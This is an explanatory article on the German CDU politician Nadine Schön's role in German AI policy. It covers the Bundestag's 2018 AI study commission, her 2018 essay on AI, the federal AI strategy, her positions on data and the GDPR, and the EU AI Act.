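# Nadine Schön: German digital policy, the Bundestag's AI commission and the book "Neustaat"

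## Nadine Schön's career and her part in creating the Bundestag's AI commission

Nadine Schön is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. She comes from the Saarland, a small state on the French border. In 2014 she became a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group, which the CDU forms in parliament with its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). In that role she sat on the group's executive and was responsible for digital policy and for policy on family, senior citizens, women and youth.

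Schön appears in German AI policy mainly from 2018 on. In June 2018 she spoke for her parliamentary group when the Bundestag created a study commission on artificial intelligence, and she published an essay on the subject the same year. In 2020 she and Thomas Heilmann, a CDU colleague from Berlin, published "Neustaat" ("New state"), a book of proposals for reforming the German state.

### From Saarbrücken to Berlin

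Schön was born Nadine Müller in Lebach on 5 June 1983 and entered the Saarland's state parliament in 2004, at 21. She spoke for the CDU group there on research and higher education. In 2009 she won the constituency of St. Wendel and moved to the Bundestag, where she first sat on the committees for economic affairs and technology and for family affairs. She worked on gender equality and the recognition of foreign degrees. She continued to work on both technology and family policy for the rest of her career.

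When the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) negotiated a coalition in 2013, Schön sat in the working group on digital policy under Dorothee Bär of the CSU and Brigitte Zypries of the SPD. She did so again in the coalition talks of early 2018, under Bär, Helge Braun of the CDU and Lars Klingbeil of the SPD. By then she also chaired the group of Saarland CDU members in the Bundestag, having succeeded Peter Altmaier after the 2017 election.

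She lost her seat in the September 2021 election. Two weeks later Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the defence minister and former CDU leader, gave up her own seat, and Schön moved up from the Saarland list to replace her. That autumn she joined Braun's team in his unsuccessful run for the party leadership. In July 2024 she announced that she would not stand again, and she left the Bundestag in 2025. She then became co-chair of a federal expert commission on protecting children and young people online.

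Schön stopped being deputy group leader in 2025 at the latest, when she left the Bundestag. Ronja Kemmer (2026), a CDU member from Ulm who now holds the digital portfolio, says she became deputy group leader for research, technology, space, digital affairs and state modernisation in April 2025. Kemmer may not have succeeded Schön directly, because Schön may have given up the post earlier.

### How a study commission works

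A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body that the Bundestag sets up to investigate a question too broad for any one of its standing committees. Its members are parliamentarians and outside experts in equal number, and the experts help write the report. In ordinary committees, experts only answer questions at hearings.

The Bundestag creates an Enquete commission by passing a motion that also sets the commission's brief. Its rules of procedure require it to create one if a quarter of its members ask for it. The parliamentary groups then fill the seats and choose experts. The SPD group introduced its experts for the AI commission in the press release *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* of 11 September 2018. Each group has a lead member who speaks for it inside the commission. Smaller project groups do much of the drafting, and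 members who disagree with a passage can attach a dissenting opinion to it.

The commission ends its work by submitting a report with recommendations to the Bundestag. These are not binding and take effect only if a ministry or a parliamentary majority acts on them.

### The resolution of May 2018

The AI commission goes back to a three-page resolution that the executives of the CDU/CSU and SPD groups, the two partners in Angela Merkel's last government, adopted on 7 and 8 May 2018. The CSU-Landesgruppe, made up of the CSU's members within the joint group, published the full text in *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018). The two executives called AI the biggest technological driver of digitalisation at the time and wanted Germany to take the lead in innovation. They promised a motion in June and a vote before the summer break.

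The resolution sets the commission eleven questions. In the first, the executives wanted to know how to reach a balanced debate on AI that puts the opportunities in the foreground, although that emphasis already favors one side. Other questions are more open, such as whether there are areas of life in which using AI would be ethically indefensible or ethically required. The commission was also asked whose values a decision rests on, and who makes sure it is lawful, if a machine decides faster than a human and supposedly more rationally. Further questions cover what happens to collective bargaining and to employees' say in their companies, and how data protection can do justice to both technical progress and privacy.

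Nearly half of the list concerns competitiveness, research funding and bringing research to market. The list does not mention autonomous weapons. It also contains nothing about AI systems that fail or escape control on a large scale, although the preamble raises the question of how far human decision-making power is indispensable.

Schön was a deputy group leader responsible for digital policy, and so belonged to one of the two executives behind this resolution. The resolution contains no individual names, so it does not show which questions, if any, were hers.

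By June two opposition groups, the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) and the Left, had joined the CDU/CSU and the SPD in sponsoring the motion that reached the plenary, printed paper 19/2978. Its title replaced the May resolution's "societal responsibility and economic potential" with "economic, social and ecological potential". The Greens had taken part in the talks, and one of their speakers later thanked the coalition for accepting Green ideas, but they did not sign the motion. The right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD) did not sign it either.

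### The debate of 28 June 2018

The Bundestag allotted an hour to the motion. According to the Bundestag's minutes (2018), Schön spoke third, after Sören Bartol of the SPD and Uwe Kamann of the AfD, and was the first of four speakers for the CDU/CSU.

Schön began her speech with Sophia, a humanoid robot that had greeted guests at the Munich Security Conference, and the box of facts that Google shows next to its search results. When she used "World Cup" as a sample search term, a Green colleague called out that it was a bad example, since Germany had dropped out of the tournament the day before. Schön argued that people had long been using AI without noticing. She attributed the ever faster jumps in innovation to recent growth in the amount of data, computing power and research funding. This holds up well as a short account of machine learning in the 2010s, and the rest of the speech gets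 little more technical.

She then described two kinds of fantasy about AI. Some people think of the Terminator and machines taking power over humans, while others hope that AI will end hunger, prevent epidemics and cure diseases. She did not say which was nearer the truth, but she insisted that AI was no passing fashion. Using the wording of the May resolution, she said it was the biggest driver of digitalisation and was already shaping medicine, transport, manufacturing, insurance and even the management of large companies.

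Schön's sharpest remarks were about China. She said the main forces behind AI were large American corporations and the People's Republic, and that China was developing and using the technology on the basis of very different values. Personality rights, data protection and respect for individual dignity played a subordinate role there, and sometimes none. She concluded that Germany's answers had to take account of how other countries saw AI. She said the CDU/CSU wanted to shape the change according to its own society's values, so Germany had to develop solutions itself and get them into the economy. If it only applied other people's technology, others would shape the change for it.

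Why a commission, then? Schön called the Bundestag the heart of democracy and the best place for a debate that concerned the whole of society. Scientists, theologians, entrepreneurs, employers and unions would sit down with members of parliament, and the debate would also include the population. She gave the commission a list of tasks:

- to establish where Germany stood internationally,
- to discuss ethical standards and draw up principles for research and use,
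- to work out how AI was changing working life.

She said that humans had to decide where and how far to use AI, and that they were also responsible for the data that went into it.

Martin Hebner of the AfD, who had been heckling Schön for some time, asked to put a question. Before entering parliament he had worked at a large financial services company, on a project with IBM that used AI to interpret customers' letters. He said that all this was already happening, while the commission would not report until 2020. He asked what was left to define and whether she had any idea what was going on in business. Schön replied that politicians should not tell individual companies how to organise their work. They should set the conditions under which a country could use the opportunities and fight the risks, together with researchers and the companies that apply the technology. To applause from the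 CDU/CSU, the SPD and the FDP, she added that Hebner's colleague Kamann had just asked for exactly that in a rather good speech, and she advised the AfD to sort out its position internally.

Schön's answer addressed whose job it was but not the timing, which was the stronger part of Hebner's objection. Speakers friendlier to the motion also raised this concern. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP supported the motion but would have liked more preparatory work, since Canada, Britain, Finland, Japan and others already had national strategies. Anna Christmann of the Greens warned against using the commission as cover for delay. She had seen neither a concept nor a budget for the AI centre that the government had announced with France. Tankred Schipanski, Schön's colleague in the CDU/CSU group, answered the concern about timing by saying that the government would present its AI strategy in the autumn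 anyway and that work on its other AI projects would continue in parallel, so nothing had to wait for the commission.

Christmann's main complaint was that the motion had the commission meeting behind closed doors, although Schön had asked in her speech for a debate with the whole of society. Christmann's party colleague Dieter Janecek pointed to France, where the government and the mathematician Cédric Villani had discussed AI with citizens at more than 200 local events. The criticism was fair, because Schön had not explained in her speech how the public was to take part in meetings it could not attend.

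Other objections concerned what would happen after the commission finished. Petra Sitte of the Left agreed with Schön that questions this basic needed a process involving all of society, but she feared that the public would read the report with interest and politicians would shelve it. Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, pointed to the Bundestag's earlier study commission on the internet and digital society. It had finished five years before, and its experts were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to a political decision. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD raised autonomous weapons and the software that American judges use to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, which she said gave heavy weight to skin colour.

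Marc Jongen of the AfD said he regretted that nobody had asked his group to sign the motion. Schön interjected that this was false, and Schipanski then said that all groups had received the offer to sign.

The Greens, the Left, the AfD and one FDP member voted for the Greens' amendment, but it failed. All groups then voted for the motion itself. The vote took place on 28 June; the commission's English summary mistakenly gives the date as 26 June.

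### Was Schön a member?

She ended her speech by saying that she looked forward to working with her colleagues and the experts, which suggests that she expected a seat on the commission, but there is little evidence that she had one. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), the commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present. Ronja Kemmer was the lead member for the CDU/CSU from that month until the commission ended.

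The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a list of the project groups dated 12 June 2020, names twelve CDU/CSU members of parliament, including deputy members. Hansjörg Durz and Andreas Steier, who had both spoken in the June debate, are on the list, but Schön is not.

The official English summary of the commission's final report, published by the Bundestag (2020), names Schön in a footnote as one of eight members of parliament behind a dissenting opinion from the CDU/CSU group. The other seven all sat in the project groups. The footnote labels the six outsiders who joined them "expert members" but the politicians only "Members of the Bundestag", so it does not show whether Schön held a seat, stood in as a deputy or signed as the responsible deputy group leader. She helped to create the commission and signed a dissent from its results,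 but any further claim about her role, including that she was a member, would be a guess.

### What the commission produced

The commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. They split into six project groups, on business, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one, with the AfD chairing the group on the media. Two participants, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD's lead member René Röspel, later compiled a reader of extracts for a union audience. Schröder and Röspel (2020) count 94 meetings and a report of about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies to them. The report appeared on 28 October 2020.

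The Greens got part of the openness they had wanted. The commission put the experts' presentations online, published summaries of the project groups' work, opened a digital platform for citizens in the spring of 2020 and took questions at a livestreamed presentation that September. The pandemic forced the commission to meet by video and cancel a planned trip to Russia and Finland.

Most of the report concerns learning systems already in use or close to it. The commission thought it very unlikely that AI would come near human abilities in the short or medium term. That judgement has aged badly, and it meant that the members spent their two years on narrow applications such as diagnosis, traffic and recommendation systems. Among the recommendations, three give a fair idea of the whole:

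- Special rules for AI should apply only to high-risk uses, with demands for transparency that rise with what is at stake. Germany should press for one approach across the EU.
- Companies and researchers should get trustworthy structures for sharing data that do not relate to persons.
- Lawmakers should create a legal framework for "experimental spaces", in which developers can test AI under real conditions. Brandenburg had asked for much the same in the June debate.

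The CDU/CSU's dissent on data, which carries Schön's name, concerns the summary's chapter on data and the recommendations in the chapter on law. According to the extracts in Schröder and Röspel, those recommendations included preserving the balance between data protection and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), resolving remaining doubts partly through codes of conduct and certification, and examining whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should become a crime. Six of the CDU/CSU's own experts, including Sebastian Wieczorek, signed the dissent, so the disagreement was not confined to politicians.

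The report was well received. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, called it a mammoth work and a lasting work of reference (Bitkom, 2020). Schröder compared the report with 21 demands of his union, ver.di, and found full agreement on fifteen, partial agreement on four and none on two: state-funded part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers. The report probably pleased both an industry lobby and a service workers' union partly because it was good and partly because it left hard choices to the 71 dissents.

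The commission's practical effect is harder to find. The day before the Bundestag debated the interim findings in December 2019, Berg urged it to use the debate to start putting the ideas into practice, and Bitkom (2019) singled out the proposals for health care. But the government had adopted its federal AI strategy in November 2018, barely two months after the commission first met, so the main decisions on money came before the advice. In the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), the project group on business could only comment that the planned 3 billion euros up to 2025 exceeded what France or Britain intended to spend but was little compared with countries outside Europe. The idea of concentrating on high-risk uses did become law in the EU AI Act, but the Bundestag's commission can hardly take the credit. The European Commission had set out that approach in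 its White Paper of February 2020, and the members in Berlin were recommending that Germany help to develop it further.

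## Her views on AI, research funding and the use of data

Schön's 2018 essay *Künstliche Intelligenz*, subtitled "Die Macht erwacht?" ("Is the Force awakening?"), sets out her views on AI in more detail than a short Bundestag speech allowed. It fills about fifteen pages of a collected volume. She wrote it around the time the Bundestag created the AI commission, some months before the government adopted its AI strategy. In February 2019 she made many of the same points in a speech defending that strategy, and by then the opposition could question her about its funding.

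### A tool and the people who use it

Like her speech of June 2018, the essay opened with the robot Sophia. Schön then described the "AI winter", when research budgets fell after disappointment with the technology's progress in the 1970s. Interest later returned, helped by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. She declared the winter over because machines could now learn and increasingly apply what they had learned to new situations. She wrote that almost everyone already used such systems, for instance Apple's Siri or Google's translator, but that AI with human-like abilities was and would remain a thing of the future.

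In September 2025, the German AI researchers Binnig, Peters and colleagues wrote in *Cybernation Deutschland* that AI had become the central digital technology since OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and was radically changing the whole world of work. Schön did not expect such a change soon, so all the dangers in her essay come from narrow AI systems that each do one job.

Schön wrote that politicians had to keep in view people's worries about whether they can keep up, whether technology will replace their work and whether a self-driving car might make life-and-death decisions. But she thought Germany talked too much about the dangers and so lost sight of the potential, such as smoother traffic, software that finds cancer in MRI and X-ray images, and advice that helps farmers get the most from each hectare. In the debate of 15 February 2019, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll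 19/81* (2019), she added that AI could raise harvests by 30 percent by identifying pests, and that German companies were already doing such things. She gave no source for the figure.

Schön wrote that AI is always a tool and that the evil lies with those who use it. Her first example was the beauty contest Beauty.ai, where most of the winners were white. The developer admitted that he had not given the software enough pictures of non-white people to learn from. Her second example was an app that puts the faces of uninvolved people onto the performers in a video. She worried about it mainly as a means of cyberbullying.

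The face-swapping app fits her rule, since somebody has to choose the victim. Beauty.ai fits it much less well, because its bias came from the training pictures and no user had to abuse the software.

Near the end of the essay she raised another problem for the rule. Systems that learn with neural networks make more and more decisions on their own, and people cannot always trace how they reach them. She correctly predicted growing pressure to justify such decisions or at least explain the result, above all where even the developers cannot follow them. This problem is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a tool, because a user can hardly answer for a decision that the tool's maker does not understand. Schön did not say who should have to explain such decisions, or to whom.

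### Ethics as a competitive advantage

Schön claims that other countries, above all China, hardly consider the ethics of using AI, and that Germany and Europe therefore have to examine the matter carefully. She argues that if they manage to bring AI into line with their ethical principles and constitutional values, this can become an advantage for them as a place to do business. Some pages later she says that it is an advantage, though nothing in between supports the stronger claim.

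Schön presented China as the alternative. She wrote that it wanted to lead the world market by 2030, was pooling private and military investment to get there, and was using "social scoring" to watch its people and punish bad behaviour. She also retold a newspaper report about a government-funded project at the University of Ningbo that had put sensor helmets on assembly-line workers in more than a dozen factories to detect depression, anxiety or anger early. She conceded that the project did not depend on AI. She expected Europeans to reject such practices for the foreseeable future and wrote that this need not be a disadvantage.

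That is probably right, but it doesn't prove her conclusion. The helmets show what Europeans would refuse to accept, not that anyone would pay more for a European diagnostic system because its makers had thought about ethics. Joana Cotar of the AfD attacked this weak point in the 2019 debate, calling it a mistake to believe that Germany and the EU could set data protection standards that others would copy. René Röspel of the SPD questioned the idea of a race. He said China had 17 times as many people as Germany and that nobody could seriously expect to outspend it, so the Bundestag might do better to ask how AI could improve people's lives than whether Germany could lead the world market.

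In its position paper *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* of 26 May 2020, the CDU/CSU parliamentary group placed the handling of data within what it called a "Kampf der Systeme" (struggle between systems). Schön's essay also draws the contrast with China, but it gives as much room to schools and start-ups.

### Schools, start-ups, migration and France

Education was her first priority. She wanted people to learn the basics of information technology and AI from kindergarten to old age, because those who understand a system can control its risks and get more out of it. She compared German education to an ocean liner that turns slowly and called for speedboats alongside it. The plan is incomplete, as the essay does not say who should build the speedboats, and the sixteen states are responsible for schools in Germany. In February 2019 she was more pointed, saying that it was not enough for the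 states to call for infrastructure at federal expense and that they also had to change what they taught, so that every pupil learned to work with data as well as with a computer.

Schön thought Germany was starting from a good position in AI research. The government had funded work on AI for more than 30 years, and she described the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) as the largest AI institute in the world. She illustrated how fast the field was moving with the Go programs of DeepMind, Google's London subsidiary. AlphaGo, which at first trained under human supervision, beat the world champion in 2017. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the game and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Schön concluded that Germany needed its own solutions and a quick route from the laboratory to the market.

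Schön saw start-ups as the way to achieve this. She wrote that founders already had public loans, grants and a state-backed seed fund, and that a large national digital fund, financed together with industry, would now provide capital for the growth phase. Founders also needed a single point of contact with the authorities. Because Germany could not meet the demand for skilled workers from its own population, she argued that it should be easier for companies to hire AI staff from outside the EU.

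Schön's most concrete proposal was for Germany and France to combine their strategies, link their institutes and build a joint AI centre under public responsibility. She also called for concentrating funds. President Emmanuel Macron had promised about 1.5 billion euros for research, and France's new DATAIA institute had 180 million euros, 14 member institutions and room for up to 300 researchers.

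### The federal AI strategy

The cabinet adopted the federal AI strategy on 15 November 2018, as the SPD politicians Schüle, Westphal and Tack announced the same day in *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht* (2018). Anja Karliczek, the CDU research minister, presented it to the Bundestag in February 2019 under four headings: help for business, talent, a network of research centres, and values. The government would invest 3 billion euros by 2025 and create 100 new professorships. New centres in Berlin, Munich, Dortmund and Tübingen would join the DFKI and others in the network. The goal was to make Germany the world's leading location for AI.

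Much of this agrees with Schön's essay, including the emphasis on bringing research to market and the contrast with China. Karliczek named France as the most important partner. But neither she nor Schön mentioned the joint centre with France in the debate, although Anna Christmann of the Greens had complained eight months earlier about its slow start.

Christmann also complained more broadly that the government was getting lost in small projects, such as 20 AI trainers and 12 centres, and was promoting "AI made in Germany" instead of "AI made in Europe". Andreas Steier of the CDU/CSU interjected that the strategy included Europe, but Karliczek had just used the German slogan. Christmann named two European research networks, ELLIS and CLAIRE, that wanted support and were not getting it, and proposed 100 million euros for such a network.

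Schön answered that Christmann's criticism was completely misplaced. She said that CLAIRE existed and the DFKI was taking the lead in it, so Germany was helping to steer European research. Christmann called out to ask whether Schön was listening. Her objection was fair, because she had mentioned CLAIRE herself and was asking about its funding. Her criticism was also close to what Schön had written the year before, when Schön called for funding fewer places and doing so together with France.

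Christmann said that the 2019 budget contained only 50 million of the 3 billion euros, and that the government was still working out how to distribute them. Spread evenly over the seven years to 2025, the 3 billion would have come to about 430 million a year. Röspel replied that various ministries were already spending more than 140 million on AI, which narrows the gap but leaves it large. Cotar compared the plan with the 150 billion dollars that she said China would invest by 2030.

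The plan to add 100 AI professorships was also ambitious. In a resolution of September 2019, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion (2019) cited a DFKI estimate that Germany had 126 AI professors at universities and 29 at universities of applied sciences. A hundred more would have increased the total by almost two thirds, when companies and foreign universities were looking for the same people. Cotar asked what salaries the government meant to pay the new professors. On the day of the debate, Bitkom said that filling even 20 of the posts that year would be an important step.

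Schön's defence was mostly a call for optimism. She said the opposition had to say that everything should be bigger and faster, but she was glad to hear so much optimism, and Germany needed more of it and more of a start-up mentality. She also pointed out that the economics ministry already had a programme for real-world test areas, which the FDP had demanded as if it did not exist.

The update took longer than planned. In *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2020), a reply to the Greens that April, the government said it meant to finish revising the strategy by the middle of the year and declined to comment on the AI commission's interim findings until then. The revised version (Bundesregierung, 2020) is dated December 2020. The April reply does record some progress on the small number of women in AI,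 which Christmann had raised in the debate. The research ministry had opened a funding scheme for women researchers in June 2019 and was still approving the selected projects ten months later.

By 2024 the CDU/CSU, now in opposition, was dissatisfied with the strategy its own minister had presented. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024) summarises a motion in which the group called the strategy five years old and no longer equal to current challenges. In 2025 Binnig and colleagues proposed a national AI infrastructure, and the Europäische Kommission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025) set out another plan for getting AI into use. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, a 2026 Green motion by Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, asks the Bundestag to help turn Europe into a location for AI. None of these texts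 is a neutral audit, since an opposition group looks for gaps and researchers look for funding. Still, they call for much of what Karliczek had promised in 2019, and Germany had plainly not become the world's leading location for AI.

### Data from machines and companies

Schön called large amounts of data an important foundation for AI. Neural networks learn from examples, and if these are too few or of poor quality, the networks cannot make reliable decisions. Beauty.ai is an example, though she did not mention it again here. She was confident about the quantity of data. In a study, the disk manufacturer Seagate and the market researcher IDC forecast that the world would generate 163 zettabytes in 2025, up from 16 in 2016, a tenfold increase in nine years, or close to 30 percent a year. (A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes.)

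A company cannot train an AI system on data that belong to someone else or that the law protects, so Schön's data policy is mainly about access. She treated data from machines and sensors separately from data about people.

She saw no urgent need for a new law on the ownership of machine data, because companies already settled by contract who could use which data, when and how. Her one condition was that large companies must not dictate terms to small ones, but she proposed no way to prevent this in the essay. A small supplier that depends on one large customer will sign the contract it is offered, so leaving data use to contracts is part of the problem in such cases.

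In February 2019, the SPD proposed that companies with market power should have to open their data. Schön objected that many medium-sized German firms also had market power in their fields and held a wealth of data, which she did not want to open for others to help themselves to. She preferred common interfaces and interoperable systems, which can exchange data, so that companies could use their data jointly, ideally in Germany and out of reach of other large corporations. Andrea Nahles, the SPD leader, called out that Schön had not read the proposal yet, and another Social Democrat remarked that Schön's courage had gone rather quickly.

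Schön had reason to worry that a duty to share data could expose a machine builder's know-how to a much larger competitor. But in the same speech she had said that companies must share data, and voluntary sharing tends to fail where the data are most valuable.

She was more willing to change the law on copyright, which can restrict text and data mining, the use of software to search large collections of texts or other data for patterns. In June 2018, according to the Bundestag's minutes, Petra Sitte of the Left warned the CDU/CSU that the EU's planned copyright reform would restrict such mining and so affect AI. Eight months later Schön praised the government for fighting in Brussels for a rule that allowed it. She regretted that the public argument over Article 13 of the same reform was overshadowing this.

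### Pseudonymisation

Schön stressed that not all personal data are sensitive in themselves. She wanted a policy that protected privacy and also used the data for growth. She particularly welcomed pseudonymisation, in which an organisation replaces the name in each record with a code that only someone with the key can turn back into a name. She wrote that the EU had included it in the GDPR at Germany's urging.

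Suppose a clinic wants to let researchers work with its records. The patients here are invented:

| Name | Code | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Klein | K-417 | 1951 | 66606 | Diabetes |
| Peter Braun | K-418 | 1987 | 66606 | Asthma |
| Maria Wolf | K-419 | 1929 | 66822 | Diabetes |

The clinic keeps the first two columns, which are the key, and passes the last four to the researchers. They can count diabetes cases or follow patient K-417 over many years without learning who she is.

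According to Schön, nobody can connect pseudonymised data with a person without the key. That is too strong, because the remaining columns can identify someone. In a postcode area with 8,000 inhabitants whose ages range over about 80 years, sex and year of birth give 160 possible combinations, so on average 50 people share each one. With the full date of birth, there are about 58,400 combinations, and most people have one that nobody else shares. A neighbour who knows Maria Wolf's birthday could then find her diagnosis. EU law therefore generally still treats pseudonymised records as personal data, which the GDPR covers. Pseudonymisation is still worth using because it lowers the risk of working with data.

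### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR applied from 25 May 2018, and Schön welcomed it as the first uniform legal framework for personal data in Europe. In the same essay she called it out of date practically from its first day, because it took too little account of AI, blockchain and big data. Because Brussels works slowly, she wanted to start discussing a review at once. The coalition agreement provided for an EU-level innovation board to propose changes. She insisted that the level of protection for personal data must not fall.

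She did not name any article she would change, which makes her position hard to test. The most likely point of conflict is data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may process no more personal data than its purpose requires. Developers of AI usually want more data, often for purposes that nobody had in mind when collecting them. Stricter technical safeguards might make up for a looser rule, so her condition could be met. Her party, the CDU, has been more definite and wants to delete the data minimisation requirement altogether, as heise online's *GDPR* reported. This is the party's position, not a statement by Schön, and it is difficult to reconcile with the limit she set.

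Data protection authorities dispute the premise that data protection holds innovation back. When the government presented its data strategy in early 2021, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) argued that effective protection and working authorities help create the trust that digital change needs. The BfDI also regretted that the strategy had adopted hardly any of the more far-reaching proposals of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body the coalition had appointed. Schön had told the Bundestag in 2019 that she expected clever proposals from that commission and that politicians would have to implement them. She also spoke in the debate on the data strategy on 11 February 2021, as the contents list of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 209. Sitzung* (2021) shows.

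Ulrich Kelber, a former federal commissioner, made a more practical objection in a statement to the Bundestag in June 2024. He urged politicians to use the room that existing law, including the GDPR, already gives them before creating further rules on access to data. He blamed slow national implementation of newer EU data laws for delaying the uses of data that those laws were meant to allow. He also argued that building in protection from the start was cheaper for the organisations concerned.

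There is some evidence that the public wants these rights. The introduction to heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, an interview with the data protection expert Tobias Keber, reports that the authority in North Rhine-Westphalia received over 18,000 submissions in 2025, almost 45 percent more than the year before. Complaints can rise for many reasons, including better knowledge of how to complain, but the figure does not suggest that the public finds data protection excessive.

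The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, says that companies still often have limited access to the data they need for AI, and that legal uncertainty, partly from the interplay of data protection and the EU's Data Act, deters them from using the data they have. The leeway Kelber describes is of little use to a small firm that does not know what the law allows. But the DIHK asks for clear and practicable rules, advice and easier access to publicly funded data, and a good part of that is possible without reopening the GDPR. On this evidence, Kelber's argument is stronger than Schön's, though that could change if someone identified a specific GDPR provision that prevents companies from using the data they need.

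The debate has since moved some way towards her position. The Stiftung Datenschutz's *Stiftungsbrief* (2025) reports that in 2025 the lawyer Christiane Wendehorst and the privacy activist Max Schrems discussed possible GDPR reforms at one of the foundation's events, and the new federal commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, promised forward-looking data protection. That year's coalition agreement provides for adding "data use" to the title of the commissioner's office.

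## Her record on AI rules, the EU AI Act and protecting children online

Schön said a lot about data and research funding but very little about what the law should ban or require in AI systems. The European Commission published its white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed a regulation in April 2021, and the EU institutions agreed on its main points in December 2023. Schön was in the Bundestag throughout. Searches found no speech, article or interview from these years in which she took a position on any of these three steps, though one may exist. The available positions come from groups she belonged to, in motions by the CDU/CSU and a 2026 report on children online by a commission she co-chaired.

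### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets duties mainly according to what an AI system is used for.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring; exploiting children's vulnerability in ways that cause serious harm; most live face recognition by police in public | February 2025 |
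| General-purpose models | Documentation and a copyright policy for models like those behind ChatGPT | August 2025 |
| Transparency | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Risk management, sound data and human oversight for software that screens job applicants or marks exams | August 2026 (August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices) |

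General-purpose models are the exception to the rule about use, because their developers have duties however customers use them. The expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024) explains that these duties increase with computing power. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. The network says "AI made in Europe" could be a competitive advantage, as Schön hoped in 2018, but lists legal hurdles to innovation among the drawbacks.

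Two of the bans, on social scoring and on AI that reads employees' emotions at work, correspond to Chinese practices that Schön had described in her essay that year. The Act allows emotion-reading AI at work only for medical or safety reasons. Schön had correctly expected Europeans to reject such practices.

Germany missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name their supervisory authorities because its government had collapsed in late 2024, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The implementing bill reached the Bundestag in March 2026, a time Kilian (2026) called critical in a statement to parliament. When presenting the bill, the Bundesregierung promised clear points of contact for companies and no expensive extras.

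By then the EU was already negotiating changes to the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed an "AI omnibus" that would postpone the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for products. In its *Stellungnahme zu der Entschließung des Bundesrates*, the German government said it wanted ambitious simplifications without reducing protection. Chancellor Friedrich Merz (CDU) went further in April 2026 and called for exempting industrial AI from the rules as far as possible, Edinger reported in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*. In late 2026 the bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply, while the start of the high-risk duties depends on the omnibus.

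### The CDU/CSU motion of July 2023

The CDU/CSU group commented on the EU's plans at least three times. In September 2020, when it was still in government, the group responded to the white paper in a joint motion with the SPD, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), which called for a path based on European values. Two years later, in opposition, the group used its *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2022) to ask for room for innovation and competitiveness.

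Its most detailed text is a second motion under the same main title, printed paper 20/7583 of 4 July 2023. ChatGPT had meanwhile disrupted the negotiations. In December 2022 the member states had agreed to leave generative AI largely out of the Act for the time being, but in June 2023 the European Parliament added rules for it to its own version. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) attributed the greatest potential for innovation to "foundation models", large models that other companies build into their products. It expressed great concern that about 73 percent of them came from the United States and 15 percent from China.

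The group wanted the government to press for these changes, among others:

- a narrower definition of AI, so that conventional software stayed outside the Act;
- documentation duties only for very large developers of foundation models, whom the EU would name on a list;
- no copyright duties for such models, no separate compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and no environmental criterion for high risk;
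- no high-risk duties for systems that target job advertisements or merely support learning;
- a special legal basis for using personal data to develop AI;
- no large new authorities in Brussels, but uniform interpretation and enforcement in every member state.

The Bundestag first debated the motion on 13 October 2023. Ronja Kemmer, speaking for the CDU/CSU, said that start-ups and medium-sized firms had no big legal departments to handle the bureaucracy, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP replied that the AI strategies the CDU/CSU had helped to write did not even mention generative AI.

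On 15 November the digital committee took up the motion together with a government report on the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where ministers from 28 states had discussed the gravest risks of the most capable models. The motion does not mention those risks, and its concern about large models is that Europe has too few of them.

The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records the arguments over the motion. Tabea Rößner of the Greens, who chaired the committee, found it inconsistent to demand uniform enforcement while refusing an authority at EU level. This was the best objection, since the motion itself complained that national authorities applied the GDPR unevenly. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left pointed out that job advertising systems had already shown risks of discrimination. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP agreed with much of the motion but found civil rights missing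 from it, and thought that feeding more personal data to AI without conditions would get out of control. Armand Zorn of the SPD said only that the motion did not go far enough.

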